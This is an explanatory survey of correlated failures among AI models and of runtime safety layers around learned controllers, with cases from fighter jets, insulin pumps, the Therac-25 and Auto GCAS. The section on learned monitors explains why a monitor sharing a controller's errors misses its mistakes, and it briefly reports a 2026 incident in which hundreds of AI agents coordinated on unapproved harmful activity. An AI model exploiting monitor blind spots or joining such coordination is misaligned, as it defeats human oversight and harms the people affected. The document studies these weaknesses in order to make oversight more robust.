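Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and any two competent test-takers might choose the same ones. Comparisons between pairs of models are more informative. In the first collection, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differed.

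Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure removes the agreement that their accuracy would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the models would agree on about 81% of the questions (0.9² + 0.1²/3). If they actually agree on 90%, κ is about 0.46. The full version of κ also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

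Goel and colleagues measured κ for 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that κ rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and an alternative to the usual network architecture did not seem to help much. Shared training data is another plausible cause, but it is hard to test because many developers do not publish their data.

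Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, but later work has found shared errors in newer ones. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, every model was wrong. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3%. An error in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong, so the true rate may be somewhat lower than 5.2%.

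Chen also found that multiple-choice tests can hide shared failures. When 79 graduate-level science questions came with answer options, at least one model got each question right. When the models had to write their own answers, every model got the same ten questions wrong. With dozens of models choosing among a few options, one will often be right by luck, and real tasks seldom come with a list of options.

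*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which teams of small models made rough numerical estimates. After the researchers subtracted the average error on each question in each run, the remaining errors of two team members were almost uncorrelated. Averaging the estimates removes those remaining errors but not the error the team shares on a question. This pattern looks much like the one Eckhardt and Lee described.

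Designers may have some room to choose models that differ more. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the text of 38 models by how well a compression program could shrink their answers together, which indicates how much structure the answers share. Pairs with less in common shared somewhat fewer mistakes on all ten families of test questions. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability, a useful gain but far less than independent failures would give.

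### A learned monitor watching a learned controller

A second model can serve as a safety layer for a learned controller by answering each question itself and flagging any controller answer that differs from its own. At the agreement rate in Kim and colleagues' larger group of models, this monitor would miss 42% of the controller's mistakes on questions that both models got wrong.

Monitors that grade an answer directly have a similar weakness. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the small Qwen model 41%. These results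 are correlations, so they do not prove that the similarity caused the higher marks.

A developer therefore has to test the monitor on mistakes the controller actually makes in the kind of task the two will perform. A monitor from a different developer is probably better than a second copy of the controller with a new prompt, but the difference may be modest.

More capable models could make the combination safer even if their mistakes become more alike. If a controller and a monitor each fail 20% of the time, independently, they fail together 4% of the time. If each fails 5% of the time and half of those failures are shared, they fail together 2.5% of the time. Treating their failures as independent would give only 0.25%.

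These experiments measured ordinary mistakes. None trained a controller against its monitor or gave it a reason to look for the monitor's gaps, so they provide little evidence about strategic failure. Tieman and Markou mention a real case that is closer to strategic failure, the 2026 Hugging Face hack, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved. Few of the agents refused, and a monitor made from the same model might not have flagged the activity either.

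### Interlocks and simple rules

All the systems in these experiments did the same job, and their builders used broadly similar methods. A physical interlock, such as a switch that cuts a motor's power when a guard opens, does a different and much simpler job, and so does a short rule that caps a robot's speed. None of the experiments measured how often such a layer fails together with a learned controller.

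Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning suggests why a different kind of layer might do better. If different inputs are hard for the controller and the layer, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which measures whether the same inputs are hard for both and can be zero or even negative. Suppose the controller fails 40% of the time in one condition and 60% in another, equally common one, while the layer fails 60% and 40% of the time. They fail together with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in either condition, slightly below the 0.25 expected if their failures were independent.

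A simple layer can still share a weakness with the controller. A speed limit that relies on the controller's camera to detect people will fail along with the controller if mud covers the lens. The engineer who writes the rule may also overlook the same danger as the people who trained the controller. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers search for common-cause failures and change the design to prevent them. That search covers a few wires, switches and sensors for an interlock, but nobody yet knows how to list everything to look for in two neural networks.

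## Tests of safety layers around learned controllers

Two neural networks tend to share mistakes, so a much simpler layer may protect a learned controller better than a second network would. The Simplex architecture, a standard design for such a layer, is about 25 years old. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) traces it to Seto and colleagues and to Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who described it in a 2001 article. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's set of slides about that article, summarises Sha's argument that having a simple, reliable core that can perform the critical functions matters more than how much two versions of a system differ.

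### How Simplex works

A Simplex system has an untrusted controller, a trusted controller, a monitor and a switching rule. The untrusted controller does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. The trusted controller does the job less well but is simple enough for engineers to analyse completely. Every decision follows the same steps:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates what state the machine could be in after carrying it out.
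3. If the trusted controller could still bring the machine to safety from that state, the command goes through.
4. If not, the trusted controller takes over at once.

The rule tests whether recovery will still be possible, because a test for present harm would come too late. A car speeding towards a wall one metre away has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Sha illustrates the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a system that sorts a list. It has a fast sorting program that may contain bugs and a slow one that has been proved correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or delete anything, and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list, so the answer is always right.

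Checking a physical controller is harder, because often nobody can say whether a particular steering command is correct. Sha proposes letting a command through if the machine would stay within the range that the simple controller can stabilise. In his example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight software is complex, but the aircraft should stay within the limits of a secondary controller based on the much older control laws of the Boeing 747.

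The two controllers in the CardioWest console did the same job at the same settings, whereas the controllers in a Simplex system are deliberately unequal, which gives some protection against design errors. The pacemaker's Safety Mode is more like a Simplex system, but it started only after the main computer had reset three times, while a Simplex rule acts before any harm occurs.

Sha lists three conditions. Faults in the untrusted software must not be able to corrupt the trusted part, the trusted part must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers have planned for. He proposes putting the trusted controller on its own configurable chip to help meet the first condition, since a crash of the main operating system could not affect it there. He does not mention power, but a shared supply whose voltage the untrusted computer could pull down would also violate the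 first condition.

### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at 6 m/s², and the safety layer makes a decision every 0.1 seconds.

Braking from 20 m/s takes 20²/(2 × 6), or 33.3 metres. The layer has to act earlier than that, because the learned controller might accelerate as hard as possible until the next decision. With speed *v*, acceleration *a*, braking *b* and interval *T*, the layer should let the controller continue only if the distance to the obstacle is at least

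*vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*)

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the next decision, and the last is the braking distance from its new speed. Here the total is 2.0 + 0.01 + 34.0, or about 36 metres. If the layer decides only every 0.5 seconds, the total rises to 10 + 0.25 + 36.75, or 47 metres.

Sensor errors add to this. If the distance reading may be 2 metres too long and the speed reading 1 m/s too low, the layer has to calculate with a speed of 21 m/s and add 2 metres to the result.

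| Conditions at a measured 20 m/s | Distance at which the layer must take over |
|---|---|
| Decisions every 0.1 s, perfect sensors | 36 m |
| Decisions every 0.5 s, perfect sensors | 47 m |
| Decisions every 0.1 s, with the sensor errors above | 42 m |
| Decisions every 0.5 s, with the sensor errors above | 53 m |
| Decisions every 0.1 s, perfect sensors, wet road (braking at 3 m/s²) | 70 m |

The rule allows for the worst command the controller could give, so its guarantee holds whether the controller is confused, badly trained or deliberately trying to crash, as long as the numbers for braking, timing and sensor error are right. It also avoids the problem Terrosi and colleagues described, in which retraining a driver changed the mix of dangers and made a monitor less effective.

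The safety layer's assumptions may be wrong. If the road is wet but the layer still uses the dry-road figure, it takes over at 36 metres and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s (51 km/h).

### Blocking a command or adjusting it

Simplex switches the whole machine to another controller, but a safety layer can also act on single commands. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) defines a *shield* as a layer that rejects an unsafe command or substitutes another. Some shields offer the controller only safe actions before it chooses. In the braking example, a shield could remove "accelerate" and "hold speed" from the list once the car was too close.

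A *safety filter* changes the command as little as safety allows, and many filters use a *control barrier function* to decide how much. This is a function *h* of the machine's state that is positive when the machine has a safety margin, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The layer accepts only commands that satisfy

d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the limit, *h* is large and the margin may shrink quickly. Near the limit it may shrink only slowly, and at the limit not at all, so a machine that starts on the safe side stays there. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, describe a filter that chooses, from all the commands that satisfy this inequality, the one closest to what the neural network asked for.

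For the car, a natural choice for *h* is the distance left minus the braking distance, *d* − *v*²/(2*b*). If α(*h*) is *h* multiplied by 1 per second, the inequality limits the acceleration to *b*(*h*/*v* − 1). At 20 m/s, this gives:

| Distance left | Safety margin *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | 2 m/s² (the car's maximum) |
| 53.3 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 43.3 m | 10 m | −3 m/s² (half braking) |
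| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

The Simplex layer does nothing until 36 metres and then brakes fully. The filter starts limiting the controller gradually at 60 metres. Doubling α would delay its first intervention to about 47 metres and make the later braking more abrupt. The table treats time as continuous, so a real filter would need an extra margin for the gap between decisions.

The kind of evidence for these methods varies. *Towards Safe World Models* warns against calling them all "safe" without qualification, since some have a proof that holds for a simplified model, some tolerate disturbances up to a set size, and others have only worked in tests.

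### Neural networks inside Simplex

In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) used a neural network as the untrusted controller and studied what should happen after the system switches to the backup controller. Earlier designs rarely returned control to the untrusted controller and had no way to correct it, so it could repeat its mistake. Their system retrains the network during operation and can then return control to it. They tested it on a rover crossing an obstacle field and a neural controller for an artificial pancreas, among other cases.

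Proving a backup safe in advance can be difficult, especially if it has to be capable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches. One requires thorough verification of the backup, the monitor and the switching logic, while the other assumes nothing about the backup. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues took the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), replacing the advance proof with checks during operation. They proved the architecture safe, and in one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. The main controller and the backup could both be neural networks, but safety depended on the checks and on the model of how the aircraft move.

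A layer that switches too early wastes much of what the learned controller can do. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tested a layer that took control only shortly before a violation became unavoidable. In simulations of a microgrid, a small local power network, the layer kept the grid within its limits even when the researchers manipulated the neural controller's inputs.

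The same design now appears in plans for much larger models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes separating a learned controller's capability from its authority. The controller may propose any action, but its authority to move the machine depends on the monitor's continuing approval. The paper is a research agenda, so it adds an argument to the earlier experiments but does not test the layer.

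### Does the learner come to depend on the layer?

Developers can also use a safety layer during training to keep a robot from damaging itself while it learns by trial and error. The controller may then learn to rely on the layer.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues tested this in the largest of these experiments, reported in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). They trained 880 controllers in simulation, some with one of four types of safety layer and some with none. They also compared two learning algorithms and five ways of connecting the layer to the training. They repeated each combination with ten random seeds, because chance affects training, and tested each finished controller 100 times, with the layer both on and off. They concluded that a controller trained with a layer always risks becoming dependent on it.

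They also reran published comparisons on equal terms, and almost all the advantages of the "safe" training methods disappeared. Some studies had given the safe methods easier starting positions, and others had tuned only the safe method's settings.

*CBF-RL* (2025) trained simulated robots to reach a goal without hitting obstacles and tested them in 1,000 random environments. Robots trained with a barrier filter did well with the filter on but much worse with it off. Robots trained with both the filter and a direct reward for safe behaviour could reach the goal without the filter.

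*Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers to balance machines while sending as few commands as possible. Removing the safety layer and its penalty cut the average time between commands from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a quadrotor drone. One measure of how far the machine strayed doubled for the cart and tripled for the drone. The layer evidently affected what the controllers learned, as well as catching their mistakes.

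The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a controller may never learn to behave safely if developers add the filter only after training, but may rely on the filter if they train with it. Developers can also give the controller information about the filter's corrections, or penalise it for needing them, so that it learns to propose safe commands itself.

Penalties can also teach the controller unsafe actions that the filter misses. A filter with a valid proof has no such gaps for the hazard the proof covers, but its model may leave out other hazards, so a developer should test for those separately. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter corrected a drifting car less and less as training went on. The controller also drove more smoothly and for longer without ending a run early, which is better evidence of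 improvement than the drop in corrections alone.

Another view is that a controller's dependence on its filter hardly matters if the filter is always there. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains each controller with a filter that stays in use afterwards, so the controller learns to work with it and avoid unnecessary corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering need not limit the performance a controller eventually reaches.

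Both results are encouraging, but they make the filter's reliability more important. If a controller that learned to behave safely by itself loses its filter, it is unrestrained but still performs fairly well. A controller that depends on its filter also loses part of its skill, so it benefits more from a filter with a separate power supply, or from an interlock that stops the machine when the filter stops.

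A safety layer can also make a controller look much better than it is. *Aero-VPA* (2026) trained flight controllers with an expert who supervised the flights and partly flew them. By the third round, 94% of the supervised flights succeeded, but two controllers from that round succeeded in only 15.6% of 180 test missions on their own.

*Aero-VPA* then repeated the missions with a shield. One of those two controllers succeeded in 90 missions instead of 28, and its crash rate fell from 80.6% to 26.1%. The missions were almost certainly simulated, given how many ended in a crash. With the shield, 74 missions that had failed now succeeded, but 12 that had succeeded now failed. The shield made a large difference, but a controller that crashes in a quarter of its missions is still unusable.

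### When the measurements are wrong

In most of these experiments, the safety layer had accurate information about the machine's state, which it may not have on a real machine. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* examines when a monitor with corrupted measurements can still apply its switching rule.

In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated about 65 delivery drones per run, which had to stay 100 metres apart. A learned controller could make each drone slow down, hold its speed or speed up. They then corrupted the satellite navigation data by up to 60 metres in each direction and 2 m/s in speed, choosing the errors that made dangerous encounters look safest.

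The tests compared two safety layers. Both first worked out the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the faulty data. The action filter then checked each command against that situation and replaced any that would make the safety margin, *h*, shrink by more than a set fraction per second, a limit called a barrier condition. The observation filter passed the worst case to the learned controller and left its commands unchanged.

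The action filter made almost no difference, while the observation filter cut near mid-air collisions by 90%. Zongo and Wei explain that the controller had learned to anticipate encounters, and that overriding it with a hand-written rule discarded this skill.

The result is evidence against weak rules more than against restraining learned controllers. The action filter looked only one second ahead and could change a drone's speed by only about 2.6 m/s at a time, and its performance depended heavily on the exact formula. The observation filter relies entirely on the controller to respond well, so it helps a competent controller that receives bad data but would not stop one that misbehaves.

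### Learned pilots in a fighter jet

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School modified to test experimental flight control software. In December 2022, the school and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began letting learned controllers fly it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the controllers had learned to dogfight in "billions" of simulations. Those simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so the team added structural limits before the real flights.

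In September 2023, a learned pilot flew an F-16 against a human in another F-16. Defense One (2024) counts 21 test flights up to that month. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in the first flights but some differences from the simulations. Kohler (2024) says in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other and that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the programme.

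The X-62A's learned pilots flew with two safeguards, a system of "safety trips" and human safety pilots who could disconnect the AI themselves. Engineers proved the safety trips in the late 1990s and left them unchanged for the AI flights. The Air Current reports that they monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the limits keep experiments within part of what the aircraft can do, which leaves the pilot room to recover.

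This is a Simplex design in which a person is part of the trusted controller. Its switching rule leaves a recovery margin similar to the one in the braking example. The design worked and did not need information about the learned pilot's goals.

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. That is reassuring about the learned pilots but says little about the safeguards, because a flight tests them only when something goes wrong. Public accounts do not give the number of automatic safety trips. Even 21 flights without a takeover would be consistent, at 90% confidence, with a takeover being necessary in about one flight in ten. The constant software changes weaken the evidence further.

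A barrier-based layer got a more demanding test in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, put one on the X-62A for five flights and asked a human pilot to try to break its limits. The layer, Guardrails, continuously predicted what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and used the smallest safety margin along the way as *h*. It then mixed the pilot's command with the backup's:

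command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−β·max(0, *h*))

The constant β sets how early the layer steps in. When β*h* is 3, the backup has 5% of the control. When it is 1, the backup has 37%, and at the limit the backup has full control.

The aircraft completed all 14 test points. It stayed within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and turned away from a virtual fence while the pilot repeatedly tried to roll towards it. The force on the pilot exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the layer's model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by taking more control from the pilot but chose not to.

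These flights come closest to testing the layer against strategic failure, because a human pilot deliberately tried to defeat it. But the pilot was not a learned controller, and he or she attacked limits the layer was built to enforce rather than searching for dangers it did not cover. An earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), had put a barrier layer around a learned pilot, but only on a simulated X-62A.

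Learned pilots have since taken on more of the task. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 interceptions of a crewed jet in eight flights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, the AI used a live infrared sensor to lock on to the target itself, which human operators had done in the earlier dogfights. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes a parallel programme in April 2026 that put another company's AI on the aircraft and tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits. Kohler does not say how the rules work or how often they took effect, so the 2024 flights remain the better evidence about a safety layer.

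### An artificial pancreas

An artificial pancreas measures a person's blood sugar and adjusts an insulin pump automatically. Too much insulin can cause a dangerous drop in blood sugar, and nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it. A safety layer therefore has to stop the insulin before blood sugar gets too low, just as the car has to brake before it reaches the obstacle.

In 2024, Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia published a randomised trial of an artificial pancreas run by a neural network. According to UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*, it was the first clinical trial of its kind. Fifteen adults each used both the network and the team's existing algorithm, in random order, under supervision in a hotel. Their blood sugar stayed in the target range for almost as long with the network as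 with the algorithm, but the network needed much less computing power, which might allow it to run on the pump itself.

The trial compared two controllers and did not test whether a safety layer could catch a bad dose. MedPath, a clinical trials database, lists one prototyping platform, one research pump and one glucose sensor for each participant. The researchers disconnected the sensor from the participant's own commercial insulin system and connected it to the platform, so the commercial system could not act as an independent check. The people supervising at the hotel were the most independent safeguard.

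*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) tested a smaller network outside the hotel. Six adults with type 1 diabetes used it for one week of ordinary life and their usual system for another. The network needed 11 kilobytes of storage, about one three-hundredth of what the previous version needed. A review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, reports that average blood sugar fell from 168 to 161 mg/dL and that the participants spent only 1.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for low blood sugar.

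The researchers also compared the network's doses with those of the original algorithm. The doses differed by less than 0.032 units of insulin in 99% of cases, and they were identical when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. This is good evidence that the network imitates the algorithm well, but not a guarantee. A separate rule that blocked insulin below a set glucose level would provide a guarantee without relying on the network, as long as the sensor was accurate.

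### How separate the layers were

Public accounts of these tests describe the layers' software in much more detail than their hardware.

| Layer | Own sensors? | Own processor? | Own path to the actuators? | Own power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Simplex systems, shields and filters | No, usually the same simulated data | No separate hardware | The layer can replace commands | Not part of the test |
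| X-62A safety trips | Unclear | Probably separate from the experimental software | Can disconnect the experimental controller | Unclear |
| X-62A safety pilots | Their own eyes, plus the aircraft's instruments | Yes, a person | Can disconnect the AI and fly the aircraft | No, the F-16's controls need the aircraft's power |
| Guardrails on the X-62A | No | Separate module, hardware unclear | No | Unclear |
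| Artificial pancreas (2024), no separate layer described | One sensor | One platform | One pump | Unclear |

Guardrails received aircraft data and sent commands through SACS, a Lockheed Martin module that the Air Force had installed to connect AI pilots to the aircraft. If Guardrails were supervising one of those pilots, a fault in SACS could give both of them false data, and the separate safety trips would be very important. Hobbs and colleagues' plan for a neural-network flight test stacked a barrier filter, the safety trips and a safety pilot in this way. They listed loss of GPS and loss of sensing as events that could lead to several hazards, including a collision and leaving the permitted airspace.

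None of these accounts describes a test that cut power to the safety layer or the controller, so the case for independent power still rests on reliability theory and medical device failures. The experiments do show that a layer can restrain an untrusted controller while everything else works.

### Dangers outside the model

Every layer here needs the danger described in a form that a computer can check. *Physical AI* (2026) argues that separating the controller from the checker works only if the checker has valid limits, acts in time and fails for reasons sufficiently different from the controller's.

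Guardrails shows that a safety layer can enforce all its limits and still miss a hazard. The layer did not control airspeed, and its model left out changes in speed. During some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which can eventually leave an aircraft without enough lift. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and its angle to the airflow. An engineer can fix a gap like this once someone notices it, but a controller that searches for gaps might find it before anyone does.

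The machine must also be in a state from which it can recover. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead of the car in the braking example. At 20 m/s the car needs more than 33 metres to stop, so even with immediate full braking it reaches the pedestrian at about 15 m/s. The layer could have prevented the collision only by keeping the car below about 12.6 m/s (45 km/h) before the pedestrian appeared.

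To slow down for pedestrians it can't see, the car would need a rule about where they might appear, and applying that rule everywhere would make the car very slow. Engineers have to decide which unseen dangers are likely enough to slow down for, and the barrier function can then enforce their decision.

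## Machines in service: what independent safeguards prevented and what they missed

Tests mostly cover dangers that somebody thought to test for, but machines in daily use are also exposed to other dangers. Three cases have left useful records: two radiation machines from the 1980s, a system that keeps fighter jets from hitting the ground, and Waymo's robotaxis, which are the only ones of the three with learned controllers.

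### Two radiation machines with the same bug

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited installed eleven of them, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces two of the overdoses, both at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, to a software bug. An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same bug but did not injure anyone.

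The Therac-25 could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an intense electron beam at a target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-rays and absorbed many of them. For electron treatment, it removed the target and used a beam about a hundredth as strong, which magnets spread over a safe area. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. The main danger was that the machine might fire the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

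At Tyler in March 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then went back to correct it. The program took about eight seconds to set some of its magnets and checked for corrections only at the start. She was an experienced typist and finished the correction within those eight seconds. One part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position, while another kept the beam at its X-ray settings.

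The patient should have received 180 rads, an older unit of radiation dose. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. The machine's radiation detectors could not measure such an intense beam and wrongly indicated an underdose. The machine paused, the operator pressed the key to continue, and the beam hit him again. He died of complications five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same bug caused a fatal overdose in another patient.

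The Therac-20 had separate circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam. When the bug produced the wrong settings, these circuits kept the beam from turning on. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, discovered this after the Tyler accidents. His centre trained students on a Therac-20, and whenever a new class arrived, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week. New students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and some of those corrections set off the bug.

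Leveson explains in the book appendix *Medical Devices* that the Therac-20 was a computerised version of an older machine that could run without a computer, so it kept that machine's hardware protections. AECL instead designed the Therac-25 around its computer and used software for many of the same checks.

### How far the comparison goes

Comparing the Therac-20 with the Therac-25 is close to a natural experiment, since the two machines shared a bug but only the Therac-20 had a full set of hardware safeguards. The comparison is persuasive mainly because investigators could trace the mechanism in both machines. The Therac-20's circuits also stopped the beam many times, which is much better evidence that hardware safeguards work than an untested safeguard could provide.

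The comparison is limited because it covers only one bug and the machines were not identical. They had different accelerators and maximum energies, and their programs were related but not the same. Nobody counted how often the bug occurred across all Therac-20s, so the reliability of the circuits can't be calculated.

A different bug caused the last of the overdoses, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program checked the turntable's position only if a certain counter was not zero. It added one to the counter on every pass, but the counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button during one of those passes. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the intended 86.

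The Therac-25's safeguard against a misplaced turntable was part of the program it was supposed to protect against. The machine originally waited for three high readings in a row before shutting off the beam, which took 0.3 seconds and let an enormous dose through. AECL later added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single abnormally strong pulse, whatever the software was doing.

An AECL manager told the FDA that changes planned after the Tyler accidents, but not yet installed, would have prevented the Yakima accident. Leveson and Turner report this claim without testing it. The claim is plausible because a circuit that measures the beam can detect that it is too strong whichever bug is the cause, so it can protect against bugs that nobody has found yet.

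The Therac-20's safeguards contained the bug so well that nobody recognised it until after the Therac-25 accidents, and the Chicago staff treated the blown fuses as a nuisance. AECL had meanwhile borrowed some of the Therac-20's routines for the Therac-25, and the bug may have come with them. Somebody should have investigated why the fuses kept blowing, since each one was a sign of a software problem.

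Unlike an artificial heart, the Therac-20 could also be stopped safely. Its circuits could cut off the beam whenever they detected a problem, because a patient who misses a few minutes of radiation treatment can have it later.

### Reliable parts and unsafe systems

The Therac-25's software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. According to Leveson, AECL took this reliability as proof of safety and became complacent.

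AECL's calculations made this worse. In its 1983 safety analysis, the company put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number, and left out any remaining software errors. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL changed the switches that monitored the turntable and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient at Yakima developed unexplained burns a few months later, the hospital relied partly on that claim to rule out an overdose, and the Tyler accidents followed within months.

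In the retrospective *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) argues that software is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, because the same flaw can be harmless in one machine and deadly in another. A good safety record in one machine therefore does not show that the software will be safe in another. The same caution applies when a company moves a driving model to a new kind of car, even if the model has not changed.

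*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) goes further and argues that a system can cause an accident even when every part works correctly. The Mars Polar Lander's legs produced false signals as they unfolded during descent. The software interpreted the signals as a landing, as its engineers had been told to expect, and shut off the engines too early.

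Added safety equipment can also cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. It blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer to remove the hazard or simplify the design, though they also recommend interlocks. Interlocks are hard to distinguish from protection systems, and the Therac-20's circuits could count as either. The ranking is therefore a weak argument against safety layers in general, but a better one for first asking whether the hazard is necessary, for example whether a delivery robot needs a motor strong enough to injure someone.

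### A system that overrules fighter pilots

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have fainted, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014, takes over from the pilot to prevent them. Because Auto GCAS overrides a human pilot, its record is not direct evidence about learned controllers.

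Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system combines the aircraft's position, movement and performance with a stored terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity, at the last possible moment. The pilot can override it. This resembles a Simplex switching rule, with the pull-up as the backup controller.

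A rough calculation shows how little room this leaves. Suppose the aircraft is diving at 30 degrees at 250 metres per second (900 km/h). With the wings level, a 5 g pull leaves about 4 g to bend its path upwards, after gravity. For speed *v* and dive angle γ, the height it loses while pulling out is about

*v*²(1 − cos γ)/(4*g*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. This comes to roughly 210 metres. If rolling level takes another second, the aircraft loses a further 125 metres, so the system has to act by about 340 metres above flat ground. Reacting half a second late would cost 62 metres, and so would a map that put the ground 62 metres too low.

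Acting earlier would allow for larger errors, but it would also take control from pilots who were flying low on purpose. The Air Force treated such interventions as failures too. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for its fighter units, requires the system to prevent ground collisions and to activate only when necessary.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues studied what made test pilots trust the system. Pilots trusted it partly because its algorithm did not intervene needlessly and its pull-up was similar to what they would have chosen themselves. Training that demonstrated the system's reliability also helped. Trust matters because a pilot who expects false alarms may override a real one.

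Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, the highest published count. Its page is undated, but some of the text seems to be from about 2019, so the number may have risen since. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The system is still in use, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians servicing its components that March.

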